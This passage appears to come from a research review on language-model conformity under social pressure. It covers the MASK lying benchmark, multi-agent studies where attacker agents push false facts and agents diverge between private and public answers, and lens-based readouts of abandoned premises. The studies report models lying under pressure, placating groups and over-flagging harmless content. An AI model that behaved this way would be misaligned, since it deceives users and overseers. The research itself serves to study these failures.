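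Tran's figures do rather well on a rough version of this test. In the table that splits results by what happened to the answer, P(True) and the probe rank the four groups in the same order, although their signs differ in one row. Across the four messages, verbalised confidence, likelihood and P(True) agree on the order, apart from ties. The probe differs only in ranking the right suggestion above asking again, by 0.02.

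The order breaks down when turn 1 is included. Verbalised confidence was higher there than after any of the four messages, and likelihood was lower. But a fixed shift in each measure at turn 2 would have this effect. Taking the message that asks again as the baseline removes any such shift:

| Compared with asking again | Verbalised | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.005 |
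| Gives the right answer | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.010 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.265 |

All four measures now fall after a wrong suggestion and hardly change after agreement. They still differ only after a right suggestion, by at most 0.07. The averages can therefore reasonably be explained as four biased readings of one state, but they don't prove this, since there are few conditions and an average can hide opposite movements on individual questions. The choice of baseline also matters, because the correction for verbalised confidence would almost disappear if "Again, briefly." were used instead.

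Noise could explain some of the disagreement on individual questions. Ghosh and colleagues asked for verbalised confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. If two equally good readings of one quantity correlate at 0.25, each correlates with the quantity at only about 0.5, so neither can correlate closely with any other measure.

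Each reading also concerns the model's current answer, which may change from "Canberra" at turn 1 to "Sydney" at turn 2. Suppose the model rates Canberra at 0.90 and Sydney at 0.05 throughout, but starts answering "Sydney" to placate the user. Confidence in the current answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.05, even though neither rating had changed. A researcher can avoid this by scoring both claims after every message, regardless of the model's answer.

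A proper test would keep the claim fixed and use many messages at the same turn, including several neutral ones to estimate each measure's shift separately. Without these separate estimates, a researcher could make the one-state account fit any result by assuming a new bias for every message.

It would also help to know how strong the evidence is at each point in the dialogue. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) controlled the strength of evidence by showing models simple images, such as two patches with different contrast, and varying the difficulty. If one noisy internal variable determines both the choice and the confidence, then as the images get easier, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones, because when a model gets an easy image wrong, the variable has usually landed only just on the wrong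 side. The gap between the answer logits followed this pattern in the simple tasks but not in complex visual reasoning. The coin flips in BayesBench would give a similar measure of evidence strength within a dialogue, and a researcher could take all four readings after each flip.

Steering would test more directly whether the four measures read one state. If they do, pushing the activations along that state's direction should change all four, in the same proportions whichever measure the researcher used to find the direction. If there are several states, some push should change verbalised confidence without changing P(True) or likelihood. Tran did no steering. Kumaran's experiment supports more than one component, but it measured the effect on a decision to withhold an answer, in a single model that no user had contradicted.

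## Private answers and public statements under social pressure

When Qwen2.5-7B adopted a user's wrong answer in Tran's experiment, it often seemed to be going along with the user without being convinced. Social psychologists have studied this difference in people since the 1950s. They call going along "public compliance" and being convinced "private acceptance".

In Solomon Asch's experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing everyone else in the group give the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that they adopted the wrong answer about 32 per cent of the time, but only 5.5 per cent when one other person gave the right answer. Most of those who gave in were complying, since they returned to their own view when asked privately.

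In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Normative influence comes from wanting the group's acceptance, and it is strongest when others are watching. Informational influence comes from wanting to be right, so it can change what someone privately thinks. Herbert Kelman added in 1958 that people may also adopt a view to maintain a relationship with whoever holds it. Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that majorities mainly change what people say, while persistent minorities mainly change what they think.

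Suppose several more users join the Canberra conversation and press for Sydney. A fork supplies the model's private answer and its next message supplies its stated stance, which gives four combinations:

| Private answer | Does not endorse Sydney publicly | Endorses Sydney publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Independence | Compliance |
| Sydney | Hidden change | Open change |

### One model under pressure to lie

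The simplest test of compliance uses only one model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, such as in a press statement.

The researchers also ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent replies count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies what each reply asserts, and a program records a lie when the pressured statement contradicts the belief. Evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs do not count as lies. A model that gives the same wrong figure with and without pressure is therefore classed as inaccurate but honest.

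*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. Five are requests to misreport a well-known fact, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation or stand by a falsehood the model has already told. In the sixth, the developer's instructions supply the facts and encourage the model to tell the user something else. The benchmark has no belief questions for this sixth kind because the facts are already in the context.

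The published scores are out of date, since they describe models from early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5, GPT-4o in 44.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6. No model was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

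The automatic labels agreed with human ones on 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. After GPT-4o made its statements under pressure, Ren and colleagues also took it out of its role and asked whether it had told the truth. Excluding evasive replies, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

MASK can't show whether pressure changes a model's belief, because its neutral questions don't include the pressure. The researchers also left out prompts that offered supposed new evidence, so that a false statement would be a lie rather than a change of mind. To detect private acceptance, researchers would need to question the model privately after the pressure has had time to affect its belief.

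### Ten agents and a false claim

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asked such a question after every round of a group discussion. Ten agents, all running on the same model, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were attackers, told to argue for a particular false answer. The others had ordinary personas, such as a teacher or a librarian, and were not warned about the attackers. Every agent spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the previous five rounds.

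The researchers ran six models on 143 questions from three datasets (CounterFact, PopQA and SimpleQA). They kept only questions for which another model rarely produced the false answer by itself. Before the discussion, the false answer made up only 0.2 per cent of the ordinary agents' private answers.

After each round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the factual question in a separate call, which works like a fork. A language model labelled the private answers and judged whether each public message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false claim.

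Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8 per cent and three to 60.5 per cent. The researchers compared private answers with public messages in exposed turns, which are messages that an ordinary agent wrote after at least one attacker had spoken. With three attackers, agents held the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of exposed turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7 per cent.

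| Public message | When the private answer was false (%) | When the private answer was true (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the false claim | 34.3 | 2.3 |
| Hedges, ignores the claim or is unrelated | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| Rejects the false claim | 7.4 | 61.9 |

Compliance was therefore very rare, at about 1 per cent of all exposed turns. Hidden change accounted for about a third.

In one discussion, three attackers named Alice, Bob and Carol insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, though he was born in Amsterdam. Before the second round, an agent named Grace, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered privately, "Based on the discussion, Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies." In the chat, Grace appeared still undecided. It remarked on how many participants had come across Amsterdam, thanked Carol and Alice for their confidence, and asked what might explain the discrepancy.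 After the round, Grace's private answer was again Orchies, "despite many sources incorrectly stating Amsterdam".

When agents hid a change in their private answers, they usually avoided taking a position in public and seldom contradicted those answers. Part of the gap between private answers and public statements may therefore arise because the agents were questioned directly in private but didn't have to give an answer in the free discussion.

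Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the claim in 61.9 per cent of their turns, while agents with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3 per cent. That helps, but an agent that disagrees with the attackers has something new to contribute, while one that agrees would only be repeating them. Requiring every public message to end with an answer would resolve this. The researchers also acknowledge that the public labels may miss implicit endorsements.

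### Checks on the private answer

The private question came after the round, so an agent could have spoken while it still held the true answer and switched to the false one later in the same round. This explains little of the gap, because 87.7 per cent of the turns with a false answer after the round already had one before it. The researchers also compared the first speaker's message in each round with its private answer from just before the round, and the last speaker's message with its private answer from just after, so no other message came between the two. First speakers with the false answer still hedged or ignored the claim 56.2 per cent of the time, and last speakers 54.0 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent overall.

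To test the labels, a judge model from a different family relabelled 200 private answers. After weighting the sample to match the full data, the two judges agreed on 87.5 per cent of answers. Correcting for the disagreements lowers the final figure with three attackers from 60.5 to 57.8 per cent. This check covered only the private answers.

The agents may also have been summarising the chat in their private answers. The question included the instruction "Base your answer on your knowledge and what was discussed", and Grace's first private answer began with "Based on the discussion". The researchers therefore rebuilt saved contexts and asked again in three ways. In one version, they asked for the answer the agent itself believed and told it that it could disagree with the discussion. In another, they used the same words but hid which earlier messages were the agent's own. In the third, they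 asked what the group had concluded.

| Question | Final answers that were false (%) | Original false answers that stayed false (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | – |
| Agent's own answer | 53.1 | 86.4 |
| Own answer, own messages masked | 53.9 | 86.4 |
| Group's conclusion | 61.5 | 89.6 |

Only 9.1 per cent of the false answers changed to the true one when the question asked for the agent's own view. In 13.7 per cent of cases, agents reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as their own, which shows that they could tell the two questions apart. Summarising the group's view therefore explains only a small part of the result overall, though more for some models. Gemma 4's figure fell from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 74.0 to 71.2 per cent.

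Masking made almost no difference, so the agents were not simply staying consistent with their own messages. Kumaran and colleagues found a strong pull toward consistency, but their model had always stated its answer before the second question. Here, most agents with a false private answer had not endorsed that answer in the preceding round.

Even the re-asked question doesn't establish that the change lasts. The agents could see the last five rounds, and the attackers repeated their claim until the end, so the claim was always in view. An experiment could test whether the agents sustain the false answer by themselves if it silenced the attackers after round 8 and continued the private questions until the attackers' messages had dropped out of view.

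The ordinary agents seem to have influenced one another. An ordinary agent that didn't hold the false answer had a 9 per cent chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary agent held it, and a 66 per cent chance if at least five did. But this comparison doesn't isolate the influence of peers, because persuasive attackers would increase both the number of agents holding the false answer and the chance that another agent adopts it.

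Speakers who publicly endorsed a false claim were also more likely to adopt it privately. Among first speakers who privately held the true answer, 27.8 per cent of those who endorsed the false claim had adopted it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have caused the change, or it may have been an early sign of wavering.

How much a model knew didn't predict how well it resisted social pressure. HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both knew 85 per cent of the CounterFact answers before the discussion. With three attackers, HY3 gave up 25 per cent of the facts it had known, while GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80 per cent.

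### Groups that agree in public and dissent in private

Several other studies report the opposite pattern, in which models go along with the group publicly but keep their own view privately. The clearest case is *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026). In it, two agents discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. Their roles give them reasons to prefer different decisions. In some versions, the prompt also gives one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a future grant application.

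At each turn, the agent gives a public answer and, in a fork, a confidential one. Both begin with one of two decision labels, so the researchers can compare them directly.

The targeted agent's private and public decisions differed in 2.8 per cent of its turns without the added pressure and in 39.9 per cent with it. The confidentiality promise was the same in both conditions, so it alone did not produce the increase. Extra context alone did not produce it either, because the decisions differed only 0.5 per cent of the time when the added history supported the agent's own position.

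The models varied enormously. The table shows how often the public and confidential decisions differed in a selection of them.

| Model | No added pressure (%) | Past obligation (%) | Future dependence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| GLM-5 | 5.4 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

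Some agents explained in their confidential answers why their public statements differed. One wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", but still considered the evidence for the promotion insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that the confidential answer is another output for comparison and does not give privileged access to a belief.

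*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a question with no right answer to remove informational influence as far as possible. An agent must vote on whether a meeting room should display apples or bananas. The prompt gives it a preference and states that other participants prefer the other fruit. When there were four of these participants, four of the six models switched to the other fruit more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one. Naming the ballot made little difference to GPT-5.1, but it switched much more often when the vote would affect a later performance evaluation.

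*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) instructed 16 of 20 agents to oppose a policy privately, described the group as supporting it, and told them that they "want to fit in and not be the difficult one". Depending on the model, 64–94 per cent went along with the policy in public. Removing both the wish to fit in and the description of the group lowered the range only to 52–92 per cent.

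These figures do not establish compliance, though. YS asked for the private view only before the discussion, so some agents may have changed their minds. The scoring also counted neutral messages as conforming, and many hedges like Grace's would count as neutral.

The two remaining studies also found substantial private change. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them debate international relations in groups of five. Each agent stated its opinion privately before and after the debate. Of the agents that had disagreed with the other four, 46 per cent changed their private opinion, nearly always to the group's. The other 54 per cent kept theirs, but the paper reports that these agents voiced a different opinion in the debate about half of the time.

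Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain why the difference between compliance and acceptance matters to a group. Their agents sit on a hiring panel of five, where the shared briefing favours the weaker candidate and private notes favour the stronger one. When an agent's private answer differs from the visible majority, it withholds its dissent with probability c. If it withholds, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. Seeing dissent can correct other agents, at a net rate γ. When nearly everyone is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

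1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The group can recover only if this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group recovers as long as agents withhold less than 55 per cent of their dissent. If a is 0, the limit is 1, so in this model agents that comply but keep their own view can slow a recovery but cannot prevent it unless they withhold all of their dissent. If they withhold less than that, a wrong consensus becomes permanent only when agents also accept it privately.

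Huang and colleagues cite this study as evidence of withheld private dissent, but only some of its results fit that description. Any agent that moves to the majority's answer counts as withholding, even if its private answer moves too. Replacing public statements with private answers improved the results only for GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models tested, public statements and private answers already matched. When models reasoned before answering, they generally adopted the majority's answer privately at least as often as with reasoning turned off.

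### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models cannot fully explain why the results differ, because three of these studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. In one, about three-quarters of its agents ended with the false private answer when they faced three attackers. In another, it went along with 91.9 per cent of unwanted policies. In the third, its public and confidential decisions differed in only about 13 per cent of turns when it depended on a colleague. The studies also differ in where the private view comes from, what the agent has to say publicly and what the agent is promised when it is asked privately.

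| Study | Source of the private view | Public statement | Private question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Training | Free discussion | No mention of confidentiality |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Role in the prompt | One of two decisions | Confidential |
| Bito and colleagues | Preference in the prompt | Named vote | Anonymous vote |
| YS | Opinion in the prompt | Free discussion | Nobody else can see the answer |
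| Baltaji and colleagues | National persona | Free debate | Separate interview |
| Mansuri and colleagues | Private clues in the prompt | One of two candidates | Never shown to the panel |

The source of the private view probably matters most. If the prompt includes a sentence stating that an agent prefers apples, that sentence is still in the context when the model is asked privately, and repeating it is enough to count as private dissent. In the factual discussions, no instruction states the true answer, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights while the context repeats a false one. Private clues are an intermediate case because they support an answer without stating it, and private answers often changed in that case.

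The format of the public statement also matters. An agent forced to choose between two decisions can't hedge as Grace did, so it can avoid conflict only by adopting the other side's position. In a free discussion, it could ask a question instead.

In *Believed but Not Said*, rewording the private question to ask for the agent's own view lowered false answers by only 5.7 points. The other agents could not see the answers, but the agent was not told this in either version, and its persona still placed it in a group chat. Any agents that were placating the group may therefore have kept doing so.

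The estimated rate of private acceptance also depends on how the answers are collected. Mansuri and colleagues compared separate calls with a single reply that contained both a private and a public answer. In the single reply, the private answer had usually not yet moved to the majority's, so the round counted as withheld dissent. In a separate call, it had moved more often, and the same round counted as private acceptance. The estimated rate of withholding was fairly stable across the two methods.

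Finally, the studies apply different kinds of pressure. An attacker who repeats a factual claim gives the model information, however poor, while a sponsor or a performance review gives it a reason to be agreeable. Based on Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, we would expect the repeated claim to cause more private change and the sponsor or review to cause more compliance, which is roughly what the studies found.

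Huang and colleagues instead compare their result to Moscovici's minority influence, because the attackers were outnumbered. That comparison is weaker. When they paired one attacker with one ordinary agent, so the attacker was not outnumbered, 45.6 per cent of the agents ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3 per cent in groups of ten on the same questions. The difference was not statistically significant.

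A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Agents would discuss Australia's capital while attackers pressed for Sydney. In half of the groups, agents would have to end every message by naming a city. Within each condition, half of the groups would receive a private question that promised confidentiality, and half would have a reason to please the attackers. If hidden change nearly disappeared when agents had to name a city, the free format would have caused most of it. If the promise of confidentiality led agents to answer "Canberra" again, the earlier private answers would have been compliance too.

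### Removing the speaker

All of these studies describe the result as social influence, but a group that insists on "Sydney" also repeats the word in the model's context. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated social pressure from repetition by testing whether models also changed their answers when the wrong answer had no speaker. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw six lines asserting a wrong option, and answered again. The lines either had no source ("The answer is B") or came from numbered people, named peers or a panel of expert professors. The wrong option was always the one to which the model had assigned the highest probability after the correct answer.

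| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong (%) |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5 |
| Wrong answer, numbered people | 57.4 |
| Wrong answer, named peers | 66.8 |
| Wrong answer, expert panel | 79.4 |

Most of the effect did not depend on the lines having a speaker. Labelling them as coming from people reduced the effect, and attributing them to an expert panel added only 12.9 points. The lines changed 67.7 per cent of answers when they appeared in a corrupted log file, which has no obvious speaker, whereas a bare assertion might look like the user's own claim. Asserting an option that did not exist changed only 15.2 per cent of answers, so the effect depended largely on the lines offering an answer that the model could choose.

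This control separates the effect of a named source from the effect of the text, but it doesn't show that the models copied the text blindly. They may have treated it as evidence, which would be informational influence without a person as the source. The models were also small and answered without reasoning.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) uses a different control, in which simulated peers abstain instead of giving an answer. Six open models judged whether content was safe, first alone and then after a message from six simulated peers. The models wrongly flagged 36.4 per cent of harmless items when alone, 56.5 per cent when every peer abstained, and 87.5 per cent when the peers called the items unsafe.

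Of the 51-point difference between the first and last figures, 20 points appeared before any peer had expressed an opinion, either because the peers were mentioned or because the model was answering a second time. The remaining 31 points are the effect of the full message. They can't be attributed to the wrong answer alone, because the full message also added the peers' names and wording, which the silent peers' lines lacked.

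Neither control rules out a social effect, and Soffer and colleagues found one by keeping the answer the same and changing only who gave it. They showed each of twelve open models seven participants agreeing on a wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, it adopted the answer 16.4 per cent of the time if the participants were also in Group Blue and 4.2 per cent if they were in Group Green. The labels were irrelevant to the question, so the text of the answer can't explain this difference. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points.

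These three studies measured only the answer the model gave after seeing the text, so they can't separate compliance from acceptance. Combining them with private questions would help to explain hidden change. An experiment could insert the attackers' sentences from *Believed but Not Said* at the same places in the ordinary agents' discussion, but as log lines with no speaker. If about half of the private answers still became false, the agents would mostly be responding to repeated text. If far fewer did, much of the effect would come from the attackers' presence as participants.

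## What a model that gives in still represents

A private answer is still text the model writes, so it can't show what happened inside the model to the answer it gave up. In *Believed but Not Said*, agents under pressure from three attackers held the false answer privately about half the time. An agent that gives the false answer both in public and in a fork may have lost the true answer entirely, or it may still compute most of what leads to the true answer. To find out which, researchers have to read the activations as the model answers.

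### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A lens is a readout that turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labelled statements, because it reuses the model's own last step. In that step, the model rescales the last token's final-layer activations to a standard size and multiplies them by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. This produces a logit for each token.

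The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step too early on purpose. The researcher copies the residual stream h from layer ℓ, rescales it, multiplies it by W_U and ranks the tokens:

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The top of the list is roughly what the model would output if it skipped its remaining layers. This assumes that a middle layer encodes "Spain" the same way the last layer does, which is often false.

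Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference. They change the residual stream at layer ℓ very slightly and calculate how the final layer changes in response, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and a thousand varied prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

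J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies the activations by this matrix before the last step:

J-lens = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves the activations unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

A made-up model with two numbers per token shows the difference. At its last layer, a high first number means "Italy" and a high second number means "Spain". But at layer 20, the model stores Spain in the first number, and later layers swap the two. If the activations at layer 20 are (3, 0), the logit lens ranks Italy first. The J-lens ranks Spain first because the Jacobian accounts for the swap and turns (3, 0) into (0, 3).

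The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix an activation's general effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. So the J-lens gives the words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

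### Reading the answer itself

The obvious place to look for an abandoned answer is the token where the model states its final answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried this first, using multiple-choice questions and a group of agents that all pressed for a wrong option. Among agents that gave in to the group, the readout at that token ranked the original letter first for only about 6 per cent, which looks like real persuasion.

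A control showed that this result was not evidence that 94 per cent of the agents had changed their minds. In the control, a coordinator told agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer, so the reported letter was known to differ from the preferred one. The readout ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. At that point in the text, the activations probably encode little besides the letter the model is about to write.

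### A fact that nobody states

They then looked for a premise of the answer instead. Answering a two-step question, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?", requires an intermediate fact, which they call the bridge. Here the bridge is Spain and the answer is Madrid. Nobody in the dialogue mentions Spain, so if it appears in the activations while the agent says "Rome", the model must have computed it.

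The experiment follows Asch's design. The agent first answers alone. Scripted peers, usually three, then all give the same wrong answer, which is correct for another question with a different bridge. For example, they might say Rome, whose bridge is Italy. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again, and the researchers read the activations just before its second answer begins.

They tested each model only on questions for which it could answer both steps and combine them, which left 3 to 9 per cent of the 45,595 in the collection. For each chosen layer, they checked whether the bridge was among the lens's 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They did the same for a control bridge of the same kind that appeared nowhere in the dialogue, then subtracted the control's rate from the original's. A reading of 0.22 means that the original bridge's rate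 was 22 percentage points higher than the control's, averaged over layers and agents, not that 22 per cent of the agents kept the bridge.

Before collecting any test data for a model, Ni and Zou registered its prompt format, layers, question types and hypotheses. They had chosen these using a separate set of questions that shared no bridges with the test set. The rule for choosing layers changed from one model to the next, but always before that model's test run, and they recorded each change.

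The table shows the results with three peers. The two lens columns cover only agents that gave in, and the J-lens column includes 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Original bridge, J-lens | Original bridge, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8 | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39 | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25 | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 0.05 |
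| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.05) | 0.00 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the group's answer still represented the bridge to their own answer. Llama's reading is above zero but negligible. Llama also ran in a different format, with what the peers said placed in the user's messages, so its very high rate of giving in may not be comparable to the other models' rates.

The Sagrada Familia example is slightly misleading, because in three of the models no agent gave in on questions about capitals. The results come mainly from less familiar facts, such as which country a person's birth city is in.

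Qwen3.5 4B's 0.85 also calls for caution, because it rests on 54 agents and the questions on which they gave in already had higher readings than the others before the peers spoke. Comparing the same questions with and without opposition is fairer. In agents that gave in, the reading under opposition, as a share of the reading when the peers agreed with them, was 89 per cent for Qwen3.5 4B, 52 per cent for Qwen3.6 27B, 28 per cent for Gemma and 6 per cent for Llama. Giving in therefore went with a lower reading for the bridge in every model. But in Qwen3.6 27B and Llama, the reading fell about as much when a peer merely mentioned another bridge, even when the agent kept its answer.

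The readings depend on the cut-off. If only the top 10 tokens count, the reading drops to 0.12 for Qwen3.5 4B and to 0.00 for the other models. With the top 500, the readings are 0.70, 0.41, 0.56 and 0.21, in the order of the table. The bridge usually ranks in the first few hundred of more than a hundred thousand tokens, which is far above chance but well below the top-ranked tokens.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens is less certain than it looks in the table. For Qwen3.6 27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers because the J-lens had beaten the logit lens there on the earlier questions. Gemma is a better test because the researchers chose its layers without using the logit lens, and the J-lens still scored 0.24 against the logit lens's 0.05. But without any cut-off, the logit lens also ranked the original bridge above the control, and in Gemma it did so slightly better than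 the J-lens, so the evidence that the bridge survives doesn't depend on the choice of lens.

Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer, with readings of 0.40 and 0.16 in the two Qwen models and 0.21 in Gemma. On average, then, these agents represented both bridges, such as Spain and Italy, though Ni and Zou didn't test whether any single agent represented both at once.

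### With the earlier answer hidden

The agent's first answer stayed visible in these dialogues, so the agent might have worked backwards from "Madrid" to Spain. The bridge would then have come from the transcript. The researchers registered a second experiment to check this. In one version they replaced the first answer with "(answer submitted)", and in another the agent had not answered before the peers spoke.

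| Model | Gave in, answer hidden (%) | Gave in, no earlier answer (%) | Bridge, answer hidden | Bridge, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89 | 62 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 73 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36 | 43 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

All four models, including Llama, now represented the bridge while stating the group's answer. The model can therefore compute the bridge from the question alone. "Surviving" may be the wrong word, since the model processes the question again and recomputes the first step, so nothing has to carry over from the first answer.

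Hiding the answer also changed how often agents gave in. Qwen3.5 4B's rate rose from 8 to 89 per cent, a larger anchoring effect than Kumaran and colleagues measured in an earlier Gemma model. Llama's rate fell from 90 to 71 per cent.

The bridge also appeared without scripted peers. In free debates among three copies of Llama, 29 agents switched from a right answer to another agent's wrong one, and their average reading was 0.20. With the other models, too few agents did this to measure.

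Counting votes from the activations instead of the replies, which might help if the activations retained the better answer, did not make a group more accurate. In the first round of debate after the initial answers, the most common stated answer was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the most common answer according to the lens was right 69 to 79 per cent. The exception was Qwen3.6 27B in later rounds, when the accuracy of its stated votes collapsed and that of its lens votes held steady. But most of its agents had switched to answers that no other agent had given, for reasons Ni and Zou could not explain.

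### What a high or low reading means

A clearly positive reading is informative because little else could produce it. Nobody states the bridge, and the control bridge accounts for the model's general tendency to represent countries or cities when a question is about places.

Another control shows that a reading near zero doesn't establish whether an agent changed its mind. A coordinator required every agent to give the wrong answer, whatever it believed, and nearly all complied. These agents had no reason to change their minds, yet the bridge reading fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5 4B and at most 0.04 for the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the same models answered alone. An agent that has been told what to write doesn't need to work out the answer, so it may never compute the bridge. Llama's 0.03 could have the same cause, so it is not evidence that Llama's agents were persuaded.

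Even a strong reading concerns only the premise. Suppose a researcher turned the Canberra conversation into a two-step question by asking for the capital of the country where Uluru stands. The model would represent the bridge, Australia, whether it took the capital to be Canberra or Sydney. In the experiment, the peers' answer belonged to a different bridge, so the reading is more relevant there, but it is still a reading of "Spain" and not of "the capital is Madrid".

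The lens also returns words rather than claims. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when it wasn't mentioned. So "Spain" could appear in the lens even when an agent was setting Spain aside. They also found that a model may represent something without using it. When a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish.

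Ni and Zou define a silent dissenter as an agent that still represents its original premise, and they say that this representation is not a belief. Their result is also compatible with *Believed but Not Said*, because they did not ask the agents for a private answer. An agent could compute the right bridge and still give the group's answer in a fork.

### Pushing the bridge back in

Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard asks whether a model relies on a representation. To test this, Ni and Zou steered agents that had given in towards their original bridge. At the last token before the answer, they changed the activations to

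h′ = h + α‖h‖d

where d is the bridge's J-lens direction, ‖h‖ is the size of the activations and α sets the strength of the push. They then counted how often the agent's most likely next token began its original answer. The table gives the results at α = 0.2, with 95 per cent intervals where available.

| Direction added | Qwen3.5 4B (%) | Qwen3.6 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 41 (29 to 54) | 19 (14 to 25) |
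| Unrelated bridge | 8 (4 to 19) | 9 (5 to 14) |
| Random | 6 | 5 |

In Qwen3.5 4B, pushing towards the bridge restored the original answer far more often than pushing towards an unrelated bridge. So the second step, from Spain to Madrid, still worked in agents that had just said "Rome". The evidence for Qwen3.6 27B is weaker, since its two intervals meet at 14 per cent. The researchers did not register this experiment in advance, and they picked the best strength for the push after seeing the results.

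The same push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The method did work in both, since pushing directly towards the original answer restored it in at least 66 per cent of cases in every model. Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6 27B's, so being readable is evidently not enough for such a push to work. But a single push at one token may also miss the way Gemma uses the bridge. For Llama, the experiment covered only dialogues with the earlier answer in view, where there was hardly any bridge.

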